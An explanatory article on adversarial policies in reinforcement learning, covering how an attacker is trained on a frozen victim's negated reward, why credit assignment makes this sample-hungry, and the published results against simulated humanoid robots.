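# Training an attacker on the victim's reversed reward, and why it takes so many samples

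## How an attacker is trained on the victim's reversed reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and learns by trial and error to collect more. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go and StarCraft or control robots. An agent that beat every opponent it met in training may still have undiscovered weaknesses. One way to look for them is to put a second agent, the attacker, in the same environment as the first, the victim, and give the attacker the negative of the victim's reward. With this reversed reward, the attacker gains whenever the victim does badly.

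The recipe needs no learning algorithm of its own. Researchers train the attacker with the same methods they would use for any other agent.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the positions and velocities of a walking robot's joints. The agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. This is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action or to a probability for each possible action.

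The goal, as Murphy (2024) puts it in *Reinforcement Learning*, is to choose the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Most researchers discount later rewards, and the discounted sum over an episode is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The agent uses two further quantities to judge which of its actions helped. The value function V(s) is the return it expects from state s if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the return it expects if it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action. If the agent expects a return of 5 from a state, but 7 if it first takes a particular action, that action has an advantage of +2.

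Many of the attackers in this field are trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) ranks PPO among the most widely used algorithms for controlling robots and virtual characters. PPO runs the current policy for a while to collect a batch of experience. A second network, which learns to predict returns, estimates V, and PPO computes advantages by comparing the rewards received with that estimate. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

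PPO limits how far each such update can go. With the usual setting of 0.2, if an action had a 10% probability, PPO gives no further credit for raising it above 12% if the action turned out well, or for lowering it below 8% if it turned out badly. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without any limit. After a few passes over the batch, the algorithm collects a new one with the updated policy, so it needs new play throughout training.

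### Two agents in one environment

An MDP has room for only one decision-maker. The standard model for two is the Markov game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. At each step both players choose an action, the next state depends on the current state and both actions, and each player has a reward function of its own. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used this model for an attacker and a victim that share an environment. If rₜ is the victim's reward at step t, an attacker on the reversed reward looks for the policy that maximizes

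E[ Σₜ γᵗ × (−rₜ) ]

where E is the average over everything random in the game, including the random choices of both players. A policy that an attacker has learned in this way against a particular victim is an adversarial policy.

Gleave and colleagues gave their attacker black-box access, meaning it could play against the victim any number of times and see the victim's actions, but not the weights or activations of the victim's network. They also assumed that the victim's policy stays fixed. They argued that this assumption is realistic where attacks would matter most, because engineers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it.

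Freezing the victim turns the game back into an MDP. Suppose that in state s the attacker takes action a. The victim takes some action v, and because its policy is fixed, the probability of each choice, π(v | s), depends only on the state. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, v). Averaging over everything the victim might do gives

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σᵥ π(v | s) × T(s′ | s, a, v)

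The victim's action no longer appears on the left side. That side now gives the probability of each next state for a given state and attacker action, which is all an MDP's transition rule contains. Averaging the victim's reward over the victim's actions in the same way, and changing the sign, gives the attacker's reward function.

Suppose a robot with a frozen policy steps left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. If the attacker drops to the floor, the robot falls after half of its left steps and a tenth of its right steps. Dropping to the floor therefore topples the robot with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. The attacker can treat this probability as part of its environment's dynamics, with the victim's behavior already included.

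*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the general result for any number of players. If all players but one follow fixed policies, the optimal policy of the remaining player's MDP is exactly a best response to them. This guarantee fails when the others keep learning, because the transition probabilities then change between episodes and the convergence proof for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q directly, does not apply. If the victim has a memory, the reduction holds only when the state includes that memory, and an attacker with black-box access cannot see the memory.

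The attacker does not know T′. Gleave and colleagues pointed out that this is so even when the rules of the game are fully known, since the victim's hidden policy is a factor in every term. An attacker with a perfect simulator of a chessboard would still have to find out how a particular chess program replies. So it learns by trial:

1. The attacker plays a batch of episodes against the frozen victim.
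2. The training program records the victim's reward at each step and changes its sign.
3. PPO, or another algorithm, estimates advantages from these numbers and updates the attacker's network. The victim's network stays as it was.
4. The updated attacker plays the next batch.

A true best response would show the worst that any opponent could do to the victim. A trained attacker only approximates it, so its result is a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is. If the attacker wins, it has exposed a real weakness, but a failed attack doesn't establish that the victim is sound, because the attacker may have trained for too short a time.

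### The best attack as an optimal policy

The same reduction works for an attacker that is not a player. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies an intruder that sits between a victim and its environment and can alter the state or the victim's observation, action or reward. The intruder can therefore interfere at four moments in each time step, and the changes it can make at one moment may depend on what happened at earlier ones.

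McMahan and colleagues dealt with this by making the state also record what has happened so far within the time step. In the resulting process, which they call a meta-MDP, the intruder moves four times per step and collects its reward only at the fourth move. The discount factor becomes the fourth root of γ, so the discount over a full step is still γ. They proved that any optimal deterministic, stationary policy of the meta-MDP earns at least as much as any other attack on the original victim. The reversed reward is one of several rewards the proof covers. Another gives the intruder 1 each time the victim takes an action that the intruder has chosen for it.

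They also showed that the intruder can compute its best attack in polynomial time, or learn it from a polynomial number of samples, whereas finding the victim's best defence is NP-hard in general. Outside a special linear case, however, the bound for the attack grows with the number of states. A simulated robot has a continuum of states, and a game of Go has far too many to list. For victims like these, the theorem establishes what a perfect attack would be, but not how long a neural network needs to find a good one.

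### Three meanings of a reversed reward

Researchers use "the negative of the victim's reward" to mean more than one thing, and the different meanings can lead an attacker to learn different behavior. Most literally, it means the negative of the reward the victim was trained on. That reward often includes points that aren't part of the game's rules, such as points for moving forward, which designers add to speed up learning.

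Many attackers instead receive a reward based on who wins. In their experiments with simulated humanoid robots, Gleave and colleagues gave the attacker a reward only at the end of an episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. This reward is sparse, meaning it is zero at almost every step. The victims had trained on a similar reward but also received extra rewards at many steps early in training, so the attacker's reward was not exactly the reverse of theirs.

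In a zero-sum game, the two players' rewards add up to zero in every outcome, including ties, so whatever one gains the other loses. Giving an attacker the negative of the victim's reward makes its training zero-sum, but the contest itself may not be. For example, a collision between two cars harms both drivers.

This made-up bout shows how much the choice can matter. The victim is frozen, and its training reward was one point per metre walked plus ten points for a win. A bout that runs out of time is a draw. The last three columns give the attacker's expected reward under each scheme.

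| Attacker's action | Attacker wins | Draw | Victim wins | Metres victim walks | Negative of training reward | +1 for a win, −1 otherwise | Zero-sum: +1 win, 0 draw, −1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 50% | 0% | 50% | 10 | −15 | **0** | 0 |
| Keep away | 30% | 60% | 10% | 12 | −13 | −0.4 | **+0.2** |
| Block the path | 35% | 35% | 30% | 3 | **−6** | −0.3 | +0.05 |

An attacker trained on the negative of the victim's training reward blocks the victim's path, because this denies the victim the most walking points. If draws count as losses, the attacker charges, because charging wins most often. In the zero-sum game, it keeps away and has many draws. Blocking cuts the victim's training reward to 6 points, less than half of what it gets against either of the other strategies, yet the victim wins three times as often as when the attacker keeps away. A large fall in the victim's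 reward therefore doesn't establish a large fall in its wins, or vice versa.

### Acting beside the victim or altering what it sees

An adversarial policy controls another agent in the victim's environment and can influence the victim's decisions only through that agent's behaviour. Much of the research on attacking reinforcement learning instead concerns attackers that tamper with the victim's inputs, for example by slightly changing the pixels of a camera image while the road in front of the car stays the same. An adversarial policy cannot do this, so everything the victim observes is true and the attack is harder. Gleave and colleagues used the example of pedestrians and other drivers, who affect what a self-driving car's camera records by moving about but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

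The reversed reward works for both kinds. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker whose action was a small change to the victim's observation and whose reward was −rₜ. They too treated the frozen victim as part of the environment, and they needed no access to its weights. On two simulated walking robots, an earlier strong attack had made the victims stop with less than a tenth of their normal reward. The learned attacker made them move in the opposite direction and earn a large negative reward. Zhang and colleagues also built a small grid world in which the victim's policy was exactly optimal and used no neural network. Their attacker repeatedly drove the victim into a trap by shifting its observed position by a single cell, so network error cannot be the only source of such weaknesses.

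Attackers of this type are still a standard way to test defences in 2026. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) froze each defended agent and trained a network on the reversed reward to attack it, to test which part of the defence protects the agent. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) lists drawbacks of using such an attacker during the victim's training. The attacker must choose a change to every component of the observation, which takes many samples when there are many components, and training a second agent roughly doubles the computation.

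A more efficient variant, PA-AD, keeps the reversed reward, but the attacker chooses only which action to push the victim into taking. A separate gradient calculation then finds the change to the observation that will produce that action. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used PA-AD as a baseline in *CIVA*, where all the attacks had full access to the victim's network. It reduced the victim's reward by 17% on a simulated walker and by 19% on the Atari game Pong. Their own method, which follows the gradient of the victim's value estimate, reduced it by 26% and 86%. They ran only five episodes per method, so the walker result could easily change, but the gap on Pong is wide.

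## Why the attacker's actions are hard to connect to the victim's reward

An attacker facing a frozen victim has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, but it often learns slowly. Much of the difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. The attacker can often change its reward only by doing something the victim reacts to.

### The policy gradient for a reversed reward

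PPO is a policy gradient method: it changes the network's weights, θ, in the direction that raises the expected return. Let G be the victim's return in an episode, so that the attacker's return is −G. With the victim frozen, an episode of states s₀, s₁, … and attacker actions a₀, a₁, … has probability

P = p(s₀) × π_θ(a₀ | s₀) × T′(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π_θ(a₁ | s₁) × T′(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

where p gives the chance of each starting state and T′ is the transition rule with the victim's behaviour averaged in. The attacker's expected return, J, is the sum of P × (−G) over all possible episodes. Its gradient follows from the identity ∇P = P × ∇log P. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the π_θ terms contain θ, so the rest drop out:

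∇J = E[ −G × Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that makes action aₜ more likely. The formula uses nothing from the victim except its return, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's network. But each episode yields only one return, and the formula multiplies every action's term by that same number, whether or not the action affected the return.

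Two refinements help without changing the average. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the algorithm counts only the return from step t onward, Gₜ. It can also subtract a baseline, meaning any quantity that does not depend on the action. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, and the gradient of 1 is zero, so the baseline cancels out on average. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, argued that weighting each action by its advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. For an attacker on the reversed reward, this gives

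∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ × ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) × A(sₜ, aₜ) ], with A(s, a) = V_victim(s) − Q_victim(s, a)

Here V_victim and Q_victim are the victim's expected returns, and a is the attacker's action. The action has a positive advantage if it lowers the victim's expected return.

Reversing the reward's sign does not itself make learning harder, because a reward and its negative have the same variance, Var(−G) = (−1)² × Var(G). Suppose a helper controlled the attacker's body and was trained on the victim's own reward. From the same episodes, the helper's gradient estimates would be the attacker's with the sign changed. They would be equally noisy, so the helper would find it just as hard to learn which of its actions mattered.

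### From one action to the reward

Suppose an attacker in a simulated fight raises an arm at step t. The victim chooses its own action at the same moment, so the arm cannot influence that choice. Its effect has to travel a longer way:

1. The raised arm changes the state at step t + 1.
2. The victim observes the new state.
3. The victim's network gives different probabilities to its possible next actions.
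4. The victim takes a step it would not otherwise have taken, and loses its balance.
5. The victim falls and loses reward, and the attacker receives the negative.

A shove is more direct than an arm movement, because it moves the victim's body whatever the victim's network does. An arm movement works only if every link between it and the victim's fall holds. Suppose it changes the victim's next step 20% of the time, and a changed step raises the chance of a fall by 10 percentage points. The arm movement then raises the chance of a fall by 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percentage points, and each extra link reduces the effect further.

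In many states, the attacker's choice makes no difference. If none of its actions would change what the victim does or how the environment develops, Q_victim(s, a) equals V_victim(s) for every action, so every advantage is zero. But the algorithm's estimate of the advantage from a single episode is V_victim(s) − Gₜ, which is not zero and reflects only how lucky the victim was from then on. These errors cancel over many episodes, but in any one episode they push the weights in a random direction. If only 5 of the attacker's 500 actions matter, the other 495 add only this noise. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) wrote in *CuDA2* that their attackers trained inefficiently because it was difficult to link actions to the victims' reward.

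A standard sample-size calculation gives an idea of the cost. Suppose one action shifts the victim's return by δ = 0.5 compared with an alternative, and the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of σ = 5. To detect the difference 80% of the time with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of episodes needed for each action is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 25 / 0.25 = 1,568

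Comparing two actions in one state therefore takes 3,136 episodes, or about 1.6 million steps if each episode lasts 500 steps. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many episodes. If the raised arm increases the chance of a fall from 10% to 12%, the same test needs about 3,800 episodes per action. These figures measure the noise and do not predict training time, because PPO doesn't run such tests. It updates on noisy estimates as it goes, and its network applies what it learns in one state to similar ones.

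### Delay and sparse reward

Schulman and colleagues described delay with what they call a response function:

χ(l) = E[rₜ₊ₗ | sₜ, aₜ] − E[rₜ₊ₗ | sₜ]

χ is how much an action changes the expected reward l steps later, and the advantage is the discounted sum of χ over all l. When the attacker raises an arm, χ is zero until the moment the victim might fall, perhaps 50 steps later. By then both players have taken many other actions, which cause variation in the return that is unrelated to the raised arm.

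*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes delayed reward from sparse reward by how often actions affect the outcome. With delay alone, actions may affect the outcome often, but the effect appears late. When reward is sparse, the outcome is nearly always the same whatever the agent does. An attacker rewarded only for winning or losing faces delay in every episode, and against a strong victim it faces sparse reward as well.

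Many algorithms also use recency as a rough guide to which actions deserve credit, according to the survey. If the attacker forces the victim into a position at step 200 that makes it fall at step 300, such an algorithm can wrongly credit the attacker's last few moves before the fall.

### A victim that almost never fails

A strong victim earns close to its maximum reward in almost every episode, so the reversed reward is close to constant. Suppose the victim fails only if the attacker opens with five particular moves in a row, with four options for each. An attacker playing at random does this with probability (1/4)⁵, or once in 1,024 episodes on average. At 500 steps per episode, that is 512,000 steps. Even after 1,024 episodes, there is a 37% chance that the victim has never failed. A weakness that takes ten such moves would appear about once in a million episodes.

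Until the victim first fails, every episode ends with the same reward, so the attacker has no basis for preferring any action, and a better credit assignment method would not help. The survey treats this as an exploration problem. Credit assignment begins with the attacker's first success, when the algorithm has to find the five useful moves among 500. One success can still help a lot. If PPO raises the probability of each of the five moves from 25% to 30%, its usual limit for one update, the sequence becomes about two and a half times as likely, occurring about once in 412 episodes.

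Low variance does not always mean that learning is easy, because a near-constant reward also has low variance. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) gives an example with N cooperating agents that each choose between two actions. As N grows, the variance of the gradient estimate falls, but the probability that an update goes in the right direction falls exponentially. Most episodes give the same reward, which keeps the variance low but provides no information about which actions are better.

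The attacker's success then depends on how it explores. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) says that earlier attackers explored only by adding random noise to their actions. A weak victim causes a different problem because it can lose in many ways, and the survey notes that algorithms such as PPO stop exploring once they have found a few good ones. An engineer who wants a list of the victim's weaknesses may get only the first ones the attacker found.

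### Randomness from other agents

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes Alice, who joins a soccer game with children she has never met. Alice plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. A plain policy gradient would make all of Alice's actions more likely, including her mistakes, because they came before a win. A normal baseline does not correct this. Alice couldn't have known how good Megan was, so the baseline is the 50% chance of winning with an average teammate.

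An attacker has a similar problem if its victim sometimes acts at random. A robot that randomly picks a bad step may fall while the attacker is doing something useless, and the attacker's policy then shifts towards the useless action.

The noise grows with the number of agents. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compared two ways for one of n agents to estimate its gradient. One uses a value that depends on the actions all the agents actually took. The other averages over what the rest might have done. They proved that the first has a higher variance by at most

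(n − 1) × (εB)² / (1 − γ²)

where ε is the largest advantage that any one agent's action can have and B is the largest size of ∇log π for the agent in question. The bound holds at fixed policies, so it covers frozen agents as well as learning ones. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, a 2026 paper on large teams, splits the variance into a term for the agent's own exploration and n − 1 terms for everyone else's. To keep the error constant, the batch of experience has to grow in proportion to n. An attacker facing a team of ten can therefore expect noisier updates than one facing a single victim, unless its estimates average over the team's choices.

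### Several attackers with one reward

Some attacks use several attackers that all receive the same negated team reward. When the victims do badly, training makes each attacker more likely to repeat what it did, even if a partner did all the damage. The attackers also learn at the same time, so each attacker's environment keeps changing even though the victims are frozen.

Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, analysed teams whose members each try to maximize the group's total reward. Each agent's update then includes an advantage estimate for every member, each with its own error. They say the resulting variance grows roughly linearly with team size. That is right if the errors are independent, but if they all move together, the variance grows with the square of the team size.

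Their remedy was to train a network to estimate which teammates' future rewards an agent's action affects, and to reduce the weight of the terms for the other teammates, which add only noise. On several tasks, including StarCraft II, this method learned from less data than ordinary multi-agent PPO and reached better final results. They also built a version for teams that receive only a single shared reward, as attackers trained on a negated team reward do.

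### What a critic, a discount factor and advantage estimation can do

The critic is the network that estimates V. As a baseline, it removes the part of the return that was predictable from the state. It can also deliver credit early, through the quantity

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where r and V now refer to the attacker's own reward. Suppose the attacker gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It has a 5% chance of winning, so V = −0.9. Then it makes a move that leaves the victim off balance and raises this chance to 25%, or V = −0.5. With γ = 0.99, δ is 0 + 0.99 × (−0.5) + 0.9, or about 0.4. The move gets its credit at once, even if the victim takes another 100 steps to fall. If the critic is exact, δ equals the advantage on average.

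But the critic has to learn these values from experience. If the victim has never failed, the critic predicts the same loss from every state, and δ contains no information about which moves bring the victim closer to failure.

The discount factor reduces noise by giving less weight to distant rewards, but this introduces a bias that more data doesn't correct. Schulman and colleagues point out that discounting practically ignores effects that come more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps after the action, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 200 for γ = 0.995. If a manoeuvre brings the victim down 300 steps later, it gets 5% of its credit with γ = 0.99 and 22% with γ = 0.995.

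Generalized advantage estimation, the method Schulman and colleagues introduced under that name, adds up later values of δ with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the estimate relies entirely on the critic, so it has little noise but includes the critic's errors. With λ = 1, it is the full discounted return minus V, which is noisy but does not depend on the critic's accuracy. In experiments with a simulated two-legged robot, values of λ between 0.96 and 0.99 worked best. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.96, values of δ more than about 20 steps away count for little, so credit for effects that take longer to appear must come through the critic. Learning to walk well still took 1,000 batches of 50,000 steps each, even though the robot controlled its own legs and received a reward at every step.

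None of these tools removes the randomness that follows the attacker's action. The critic predicts the average reward over everything the victim might do next, but each episode shows only one of those possibilities.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Counterfactual methods are designed to remove some of this luck by estimating what would have happened in the same situation if the agent had acted differently. A well-known example, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), holds the other agents' actions fixed and subtracts a baseline, the average value of the agent's alternatives. Kuba and colleagues proved that with this baseline, their bound on the excess variance no longer depends on the number of agents.

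The noise from the agent's own exploration remains, and it can be large if a rare action has a large effect. In a small example, Kuba and colleagues gave an agent three actions with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% and values of 2, 1 and 100. COMA's gradient estimate had a variance of 1,015. The baseline they derived, which gives more weight to unlikely actions, reduced the variance to 673. An attacker that has just found a winning move is in much the same position.

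Mesnard and colleagues let the baseline include information from after the action, such as how good Megan turned out to be. They proved that this adds no bias if the information is independent of the agent's action, given what the agent knew at the time. Under the same condition, the error in the advantage estimate is no larger than with an ordinary baseline.

Under this condition, the attacker's baseline can use the victim's action at the same step, because both players choose at once, but generally not the victim's later actions, because the attack works by changing them. A baseline that accounted for the victim's later mistakes would subtract the effect the attacker was trying to measure.

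With a simulator, an engineer can compare two actions directly by saving a state, trying each action from it and playing on. If both runs use the same random numbers, much of the luck cancels out. In the example with δ = 0.5 and σ = 5, a correlation of 0.9 between paired returns would reduce the number of episodes needed per action from 1,568 to 157. But the engineer must be able to reset the game and control its randomness, including the victim's, and must repeat the comparison for many states.

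Recent methods try to use less computation. *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (2025) branches for only one step and uses a critic to evaluate the result. According to *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), naive counterfactual estimates take too much computation for teams of language models because each alternative requires generating another long text. Its method builds baselines mostly from samples the team has already produced.

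### How many episodes a best response takes in theory

In games with a finite number of states, theorists have a fairly exact answer for a victim whose action depends only on the current state. The bounds for a single agent then apply, as Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) note in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*. For an episode of H steps, S states and A attacker actions, the best algorithms they cite get within ε of the best possible return after about

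H³SA / ε²

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The number of actions available to the victim does not appear, because averaging over a fixed policy removes it.

Random play needed 1,024 episodes to find a five-move weakness, but the formula contains no term like 4⁵. This is because algorithms that reach such bounds explore deliberately, trying actions they have rarely tried before. Suppose the state shows how many of the five moves the attacker has got right so far, although the reward does not. Random noise makes no use of this information, but an attacker that returns to the furthest point it has reached and tries an untested option there needs at most 16 episodes, with up to three mistakes at each of the five positions and then a success.

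A victim with a memory can be much harder to attack. McMahan and colleagues extended their result on optimal attacks to victims that remember a limited stretch of the past. The work required is still polynomial in the size of a table that lists the victim's response to every possible history, but that table can be enormous. With 10 observations and 4 actions, a table covering five steps of history has 40⁵, or about 100 million, entries.

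Bai and colleagues built a game with only two states and two actions per player, and proved that finding the best response to a victim that can use its whole history is at least as hard as learning parity with noise. In that problem, a secret subset of bits determines whether each answer is 0 or 1, some answers are wrong, and the task is to find the subset. Cryptographers rely on this problem being hard. If the subset contains more than one bit, no single bit is correlated with the answer when the others are random. Similarly, a victim of this kind could have a weakness that depends on a combination of the attacker's moves, while each move on its own appears to have no effect.

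Freezing the victim matters for these results too. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that when an opponent may change its policy between episodes and the learner sees only the opponent's actions, no learner can efficiently match the best fixed policy in hindsight. This holds even if the opponent switches among a limited number of simple policies. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) gives efficient algorithms for opponents that respond to the learner in a sufficiently consistent way, but leaves open which conditions are strictly necessary.

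## Simulated humanoid robots beaten with a reversed win-or-loss reward

Gleave and colleagues introduced adversarial policies in 2019 with an attack on simulated robots that take soccer penalties, wrestle and run past a blocker. They trained each attacker with ordinary PPO and rewarded it only for the result of the game. In two of the games, the attackers beat their victims while lying on the ground.

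### The games and the victims

The games come from Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, who built them in MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of jointed bodies. The humanoid robots have 17 motorized joints. A second type of robot, the "ant", has four legs and 8 motorized joints. Each player observes its own joints and the forces on its body, as well as the position of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues used four games:

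- **You Shall Not Pass.** Two humanoids start face to face. The runner wins by reaching a finish line behind the blocker, and the blocker wins if the runner fails to get there.
- **Kick and Defend.** This is a penalty shootout. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalie wins, as long as it has stayed close to the goal.
- **Sumo Humans.** Two humanoids wrestle in a round arena, and a player wins by staying up after the other has fallen.
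- **Sumo Ants.** Two ants play the same game.

The victims were the runner, the kicker and the wrestlers. Bansal and colleagues had trained them by self-play, in which agents learn by playing against copies of themselves or against an opponent that is also learning. Training against the opponent's latest version let one agent get too far ahead, so they used randomly chosen older versions. Each victim trained for between 680 and 1,360 million steps. The reward at the end of each game was 1,000 points for a win and minus 1,000 for a loss. Because an untrained robot almost never wins by chance, for roughly the first 10–15% of training they also rewarded basic skills such as standing and moving forward.

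The victims were quite robust in some respects. Bansal and colleagues exposed a sumo humanoid to simulated wind, which it had never encountered in training. At the weakest force they reported, it stayed up for an average of 372 out of 500 steps, compared with 179 for a robot that had only learned to walk. But according to OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, agents that learned together tended to specialize against each other and fail against unfamiliar opponents. To counter this, OpenAI trained each agent against a more varied group.

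OpenAI released the games and the trained agents, and researchers still use them. *PolicyGuard* (2026), for example, uses versions of these agents to test a defence against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make an agent misbehave.

### The attacker's reward

Each attacker started as a randomly initialized network and trained for 20 million steps against one frozen victim. The attacker received the same reward for a tie as for a loss.

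In You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend, one side wins by default when time runs out, so ties matter mainly in sumo. Bansal and colleagues had penalized both sumo wrestlers 1,000 points for a draw. An exact reversal of the victim's reward would have given the attacker as much for a draw as for a win, so the attacker could have earned the maximum by keeping out of reach until time ran out. Gleave and colleagues penalized ties instead, so the attacker had to look for ways to make the victim fall.

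Gleave and colleagues also changed a rule of sumo. Originally, if a player fell before its opponent had touched it, the result was a tie. They counted this as a win for the player still standing, so an attacker could win without contact.

The attacker's reward also differed from a normal opponent's. Bansal and colleagues gave a successful blocker its 1,000 points only if it was standing at the end, and gave a successful goalie 500 extra points for standing. Gleave and colleagues describe a reward that depends only on the result, so an attacker could earn the full amount while lying on the ground.

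*Keep on Going* (2025), a later paper on humanoid robots, moves further away from an exact reversal. It trains a robot's motion controller against an attacker rewarded for safety failures as well as for reducing the controller's expected return. The stated reason is that an attacker in a purely zero-sum game may stop improving, which leaves the controller overfitted to a weak opponent.

### Results against each victim

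The table compares the attackers with normal opponents trained by self-play. The win rates for both come from the original experiment and the slides of Gleave (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The last column covers two baselines, an opponent that moves at random and one that applies no force to its joints.

| Game | Normal opponent wins | Attacker wins | Random or motionless opponent wins |
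|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% | 30–50% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% | under 1% |

Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers per victim, with different random seeds, and reported the win rate of the best one over 1,000 games. Chance could shift a rate of 86% by only about two percentage points over that many games. Choosing the best of five affects the reported rate more, because a typical training run would do worse. One successful run is enough to show that a victim can be beaten, but it gives less evidence of how reliably the training works.

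In both You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend, the attackers never stood up. They lay in contorted positions and moved their limbs in ways that looked random, and the victims fell over or failed to kick the ball. Random movement alone was not enough to win You Shall Not Pass, since a baseline opponent that moved at random almost never stopped the runner. The Kick and Defend result is less striking because the kicker lost up to half of its games even against a goalie that did nothing useful.

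In Sumo Humans, a player that falls loses immediately, so the attacker could not lie down. Instead, it learned to kneel stably in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the attackers won 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did.

A replication, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found a similar pattern with a reward of 1,000 for a win and −1,000 otherwise. Its attackers won 71% of games in You Shall Not Pass and 81% in Kick and Defend, again without standing up. In Sumo Humans they won 70%, 12% and 36% against the three victims. The replication is better evidence for the general pattern than for the exact rates, because some of its figures are doubtful. For example, the appendix appears to give the first sumo victim 37% of the wins, which is impossible if the attacker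 won 70%.

### A victim that cannot see its opponent

An attacker on the ground might still win by getting in the victim's way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the victims. They replaced the part of the observation that shows the opponent's position with fixed values from a typical start of a game. They left the victim's network unchanged and used the same attackers. These are the results in You Shall Not Pass:

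| Blocker | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker, but its win rate against the attacker rose from 14% to 99%. A physical obstacle would stop a blind runner at least as well as a sighted one, so the attacker must have been winning through what the runner observed. It never shoved the runner or blocked its path. It could affect its own reward only through the runner's network, and this indirectness makes credit assignment difficult.

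The four win rates also form a cycle. The attacker beats the sighted runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the masked runner, which beats the attacker. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, compared the cycle to rock-paper-scissors and suggested that it may explain why self-play left the victims vulnerable. Self-play works best when an agent that beats its current opponent also beats weaker ones, which isn't the case in these games.

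Gleave and colleagues saw a similar but less clear effect of masking in the other games. The replication reproduced the masking effect only in You Shall Not Pass, where the masked runner won more than 99% of games against the attacker. In the other games, the masked victims did badly against nearly every opponent. The replication attributes this to the mask holding fixed some observations that give the opponent's position relative to the victim, which makes the opponent appear to move with the victim as it walks. It suggests that Gleave and colleagues had corrected for the victim's movement. The evidence that attackers work entirely through the victim's observations is therefore strong for You Shall Not Pass and weaker for the other games.

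### Humanoid and ant bodies

Image classifiers tend to be easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions. Gleave and colleagues expected the same of their victims, because an attacker with more joints can manipulate more numbers in the victim's observation. In the two sumo games they compared, a humanoid's joint positions contribute 24 numbers to its opponent's observation, and an ant's contribute 15. The attackers won far less often in Sumo Ants than in the humanoid game. In the replication, the attackers failed against all four ants. The victims won 60–71% of games against trained attackers, about the same as the 65–77% they won against an opponent moving at random.

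This fits the hypothesis, but the two bodies also differ in stability. In an interview with Filan (2020), Gleave said that an ant stays up easily because it has four legs and a low centre of mass, whereas a humanoid has to balance constantly. An ant may therefore just stand there when confused, while a humanoid falls over. Filan suggested having an ant attack a humanoid, which would change the attacker's body but not the victim's. Gleave and colleagues had not done this because they wanted to attack agents trained by OpenAI, which had not trained any for that match.

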